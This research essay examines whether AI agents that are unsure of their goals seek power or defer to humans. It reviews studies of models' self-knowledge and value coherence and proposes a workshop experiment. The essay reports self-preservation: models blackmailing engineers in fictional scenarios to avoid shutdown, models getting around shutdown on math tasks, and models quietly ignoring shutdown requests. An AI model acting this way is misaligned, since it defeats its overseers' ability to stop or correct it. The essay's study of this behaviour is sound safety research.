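The theory of uncertain goals assumes what Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, calls a clean agent, which has a slot that holds its goal and an engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. A messy agent's behavior comes from a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations trigger, with no sharp line between its goals, beliefs and abilities. Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle of a spectrum between the two. People can plan for almost any task someone describes to them, but they also take a cookie because they happened to walk past the jar.

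An agent unsure of its goal is a clean agent with several candidate goals. When it learns which is right, it discards the others and pursues the remaining one as capably as before. A messy agent might learn which goal is right and still be unable to pursue it well. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an animal rights advocate takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. He probably does the job worse than someone who enjoys it, because his compassion interferes.

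This kind of clumsiness may not weaken the pull toward power much. Suppose the robot that expects a message at the hub is good only at pursuing A, and would get a fraction $f$ of the reward if its goal turned out to be B or C. With equal credences, going to the hub is worth $2.7 + 5.4f$ and entering A directly is worth 3, so the hub is better if $f$ is above about 6%.

A greater obstacle is that the agent may not plan at all in a given case. Carlsmith's framework for power-seeking requires that planning drive the AI's behavior and that the AI stick to its plan long enough to carry it out. A language model may be able to write an excellent plan without choosing its own actions by planning. Option value does not influence a choice the agent makes without considering what it will be able to do later.

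### What language models know about themselves

If a model could already describe its own goals accurately, it would have less to learn about them. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this by fine-tuning them (training them further on a narrow set of examples). According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), models that had learned to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries.

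The same paper describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues that bears more directly on goals. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights, such as how much price should count against size when choosing an apartment. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports. Because these models had several values with fixed weights that they could already roughly report, they are examples of plurality with little left to discover.

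In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that made it broadly harmful, then on data that reversed the change. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and repaired versions did.

Models seem to know much less about dispositions that no one deliberately trained into them. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested models from six laboratories on nine evaluations of behavior such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. They asked each model to predict how often it would do these things in different situations, then correlated the predictions with its actual behavior. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the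 differences between situations perfectly, and 0 would mean that they didn't track them at all.

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, asked the same about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
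| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself correlated only slightly more with its own behavior (0.27) than with other models' behavior (0.25). Models also predicted better behavior from themselves than from AI agents in general. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that worked from a description predicted rates 0.15 lower for themselves. Larger models' answers about themselves were no more accurate, though the confidence interval allowed for a small improvement.

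These results are compatible with the fine-tuning experiments, because a single strong, recently trained disposition is easier to report than a pattern across hundreds of ordinary situations. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the models would describe any AI, rather than only themselves, so Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general is a useful control.

Models can be ignorant of their own dispositions, but that is different from being unsure of their goals. Someone who always puts their friends before their work may wrongly believe that they care more about their work. Learning the truth would correct their description of themselves without changing what they do. The option-value argument applies only to agents whose choices depend on their credences about their goals, and a model's wrong answer to a question about itself doesn't show that it is such an agent.

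The experiments also suggest that outsiders with good records may know a model's dispositions better than the model does, and so could supply the missing information. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model records of its own behavior, its predictions reached a correlation of 0.19. A different model with the same records reached 0.28. Even if outsiders do know better, the model has a reason to defer to them only if they also want its goal achieved.

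When the researchers fine-tuned four models on records of their own behavior, the models got better at predicting that behavior. But the training also changed the behavior, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such training is closer to influencing a goal than to discovering one.

### Whether one utility function fits

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many forced choices between outcomes and reported that a utility function fitted the answers, more closely for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4% and a minimum of 88.9%.

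Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never choose an outcome less often when it becomes more attractive. They counted how many of the resulting seven-step sequences met this condition:

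| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 45% makes the whole sequence fail. Seven different rates in random order would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so even the lowest score reflects a lot of structure. But a model that always chose the same side would pass without responding to the improvements.

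Indeterminate values don't explain the failures. Suppose a model chooses between the arts charity and the homeless charity by picking a weight at random between 0.3 and 0.6 each time. It favors the arts about 52% of the time when the box would do 10 units of good there, and about 56% when it would do 10.5. Improving an option may barely change how often such a model picks it, but it shouldn't make the model pick it less often. Reversals look more like noise, or like an if-else compromise in which a change of wording changes which value the model applies.

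A good fit wouldn't show that a model is sure of its goal either, since an agent that is unsure of its goal but expects no evidence about it acts as if it had fixed weights. To distinguish an agent that is unsure of its goal from one that has several goals, researchers have to test whether the prospect of evidence changes what the agent does.

A model's preferences between sentences may also have little to do with how it acts. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behavior. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) instead had models choose actions with uncertain results and estimated their preferences from those choices. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

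### Whether trained character holds across contexts

Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. Efforts to shape the character of the company's Claude models have often changed their behavior only in narrow contexts. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a review on LessWrong, gives the example of models that blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits.

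This is what one would expect if training often adds another clause to an if-else compromise. A model that was unsure of its goal and treated the training as evidence about that goal should have applied what it learned wherever the goal was relevant.

The evidence so far fits plurality, if-else compromises and some indeterminacy better than uncertainty about a final goal. But most of the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these possibilities. Developers could also build systems with explicit credences over goals, and the theory would apply much more directly to them.

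### An experiment that would test the theory

No published experiment seems to have varied how unsure a trained system is of its own goal and then measured whether it gathers resources or accepts shutdown. Hadfield-Menell et al. and Benavoli et al. varied uncertainty in simulations, but they programmed their robots to maximize expected utility. Experiments on language models have varied other things. For example, *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) changes a small model's internal activity to make it more likely to choose shutdown.

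The shutdown tests that Thorstad reviews come a little closer, because they vary how clear the instructions are. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to comply reduced this rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. The models may have been unsure which instruction took priority, or the extra instructions may have outweighed the task.

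In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions and other computer tasks, and tested seven models with and without a tool for verifying the sender's signature. On one set of tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 11.7% of requests when it had the tool and 47.5% when it didn't. For Anthropic's Fable 5, the figures were 0% and 23%. Being able to verify the sender seems to have improved compliance, but the version with the tool also named a trusted operator and offered an explicit way to stop, which may account for some of the difference. The models' uncertainty was about whether the request was genuine rather than about their own goals.

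A direct test could adapt the hub example. An agent runs a simulated workshop that can make one of three products, and only the product on a customer's order form counts. The agent can commit to product A at once, for a payment of 9 if A is right, or first spend a step obtaining equipment for all three, which reduces the payment to 8.1. The experimenters would vary only what they tell it about the order:

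| What the agent is told | Commit to A | Get the equipment | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is for A | 9 | 8.1 | Commit |
| Each product is equally likely, and the form is lost | 3 | 2.7 | Commit |
| The customer values each product a third as much | 3 | 2.7 | Commit |
| Each product is equally likely, and the form arrives after the next step | 3 | 8.1 | Get the equipment |

An agent should behave the same way when the form is lost as when the customer has three values, because the average goal is the same in both cases. Any extra demand for equipment when the form is on its way would then measure option value. The experimenters could also make the form's arrival uncertain. As with the hub, an agent that maximizes expected utility should switch to getting the equipment once the chance that the form arrives in time exceeds about 5.6%.

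The experiment would test deference by having an operator sometimes tell the agent to stop. Some operators would have read the form and want the customer satisfied, while others would know nothing about the order. An unsure agent should obey the informed operators more readily, but less so if it could ignore the instruction and read the form itself. Biyani and colleagues' signature check would keep doubts about the sender from confusing the result. The experimenters should also count agents that quietly carry on working, since these accounted for 77% of the failures to comply in the runs without that check.

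A language model in this workshop would be pursuing a goal from its instructions, not necessarily one that training gave it. To study trained goals, researchers could fine-tune a model on choices that fit two goals equally well, as in the cheese experiment, and then offer it a document showing which goal they meant. If achieving the right goal scores 10 points and the wrong one scores none, an agent with equal credence in both should give up as many as 5 points to read the document, and then act on it. An agent that puts fixed weights on the two goals should give up nothing. A model that gave up points to read the document but then behaved as before might just have a habit of gathering information.

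Habits would also be a problem with reinforcement learners. An agent that always found a message at the hub during training would learn to go there even if it had no credences about its goal. Researchers would have to teach it to read a sign that shows whether there is a message at the hub, then test it in unfamiliar mazes where the sign shows there is none. An agent that plans from its credences would enter A directly, while one that had only learned a habit would still go to the hub.
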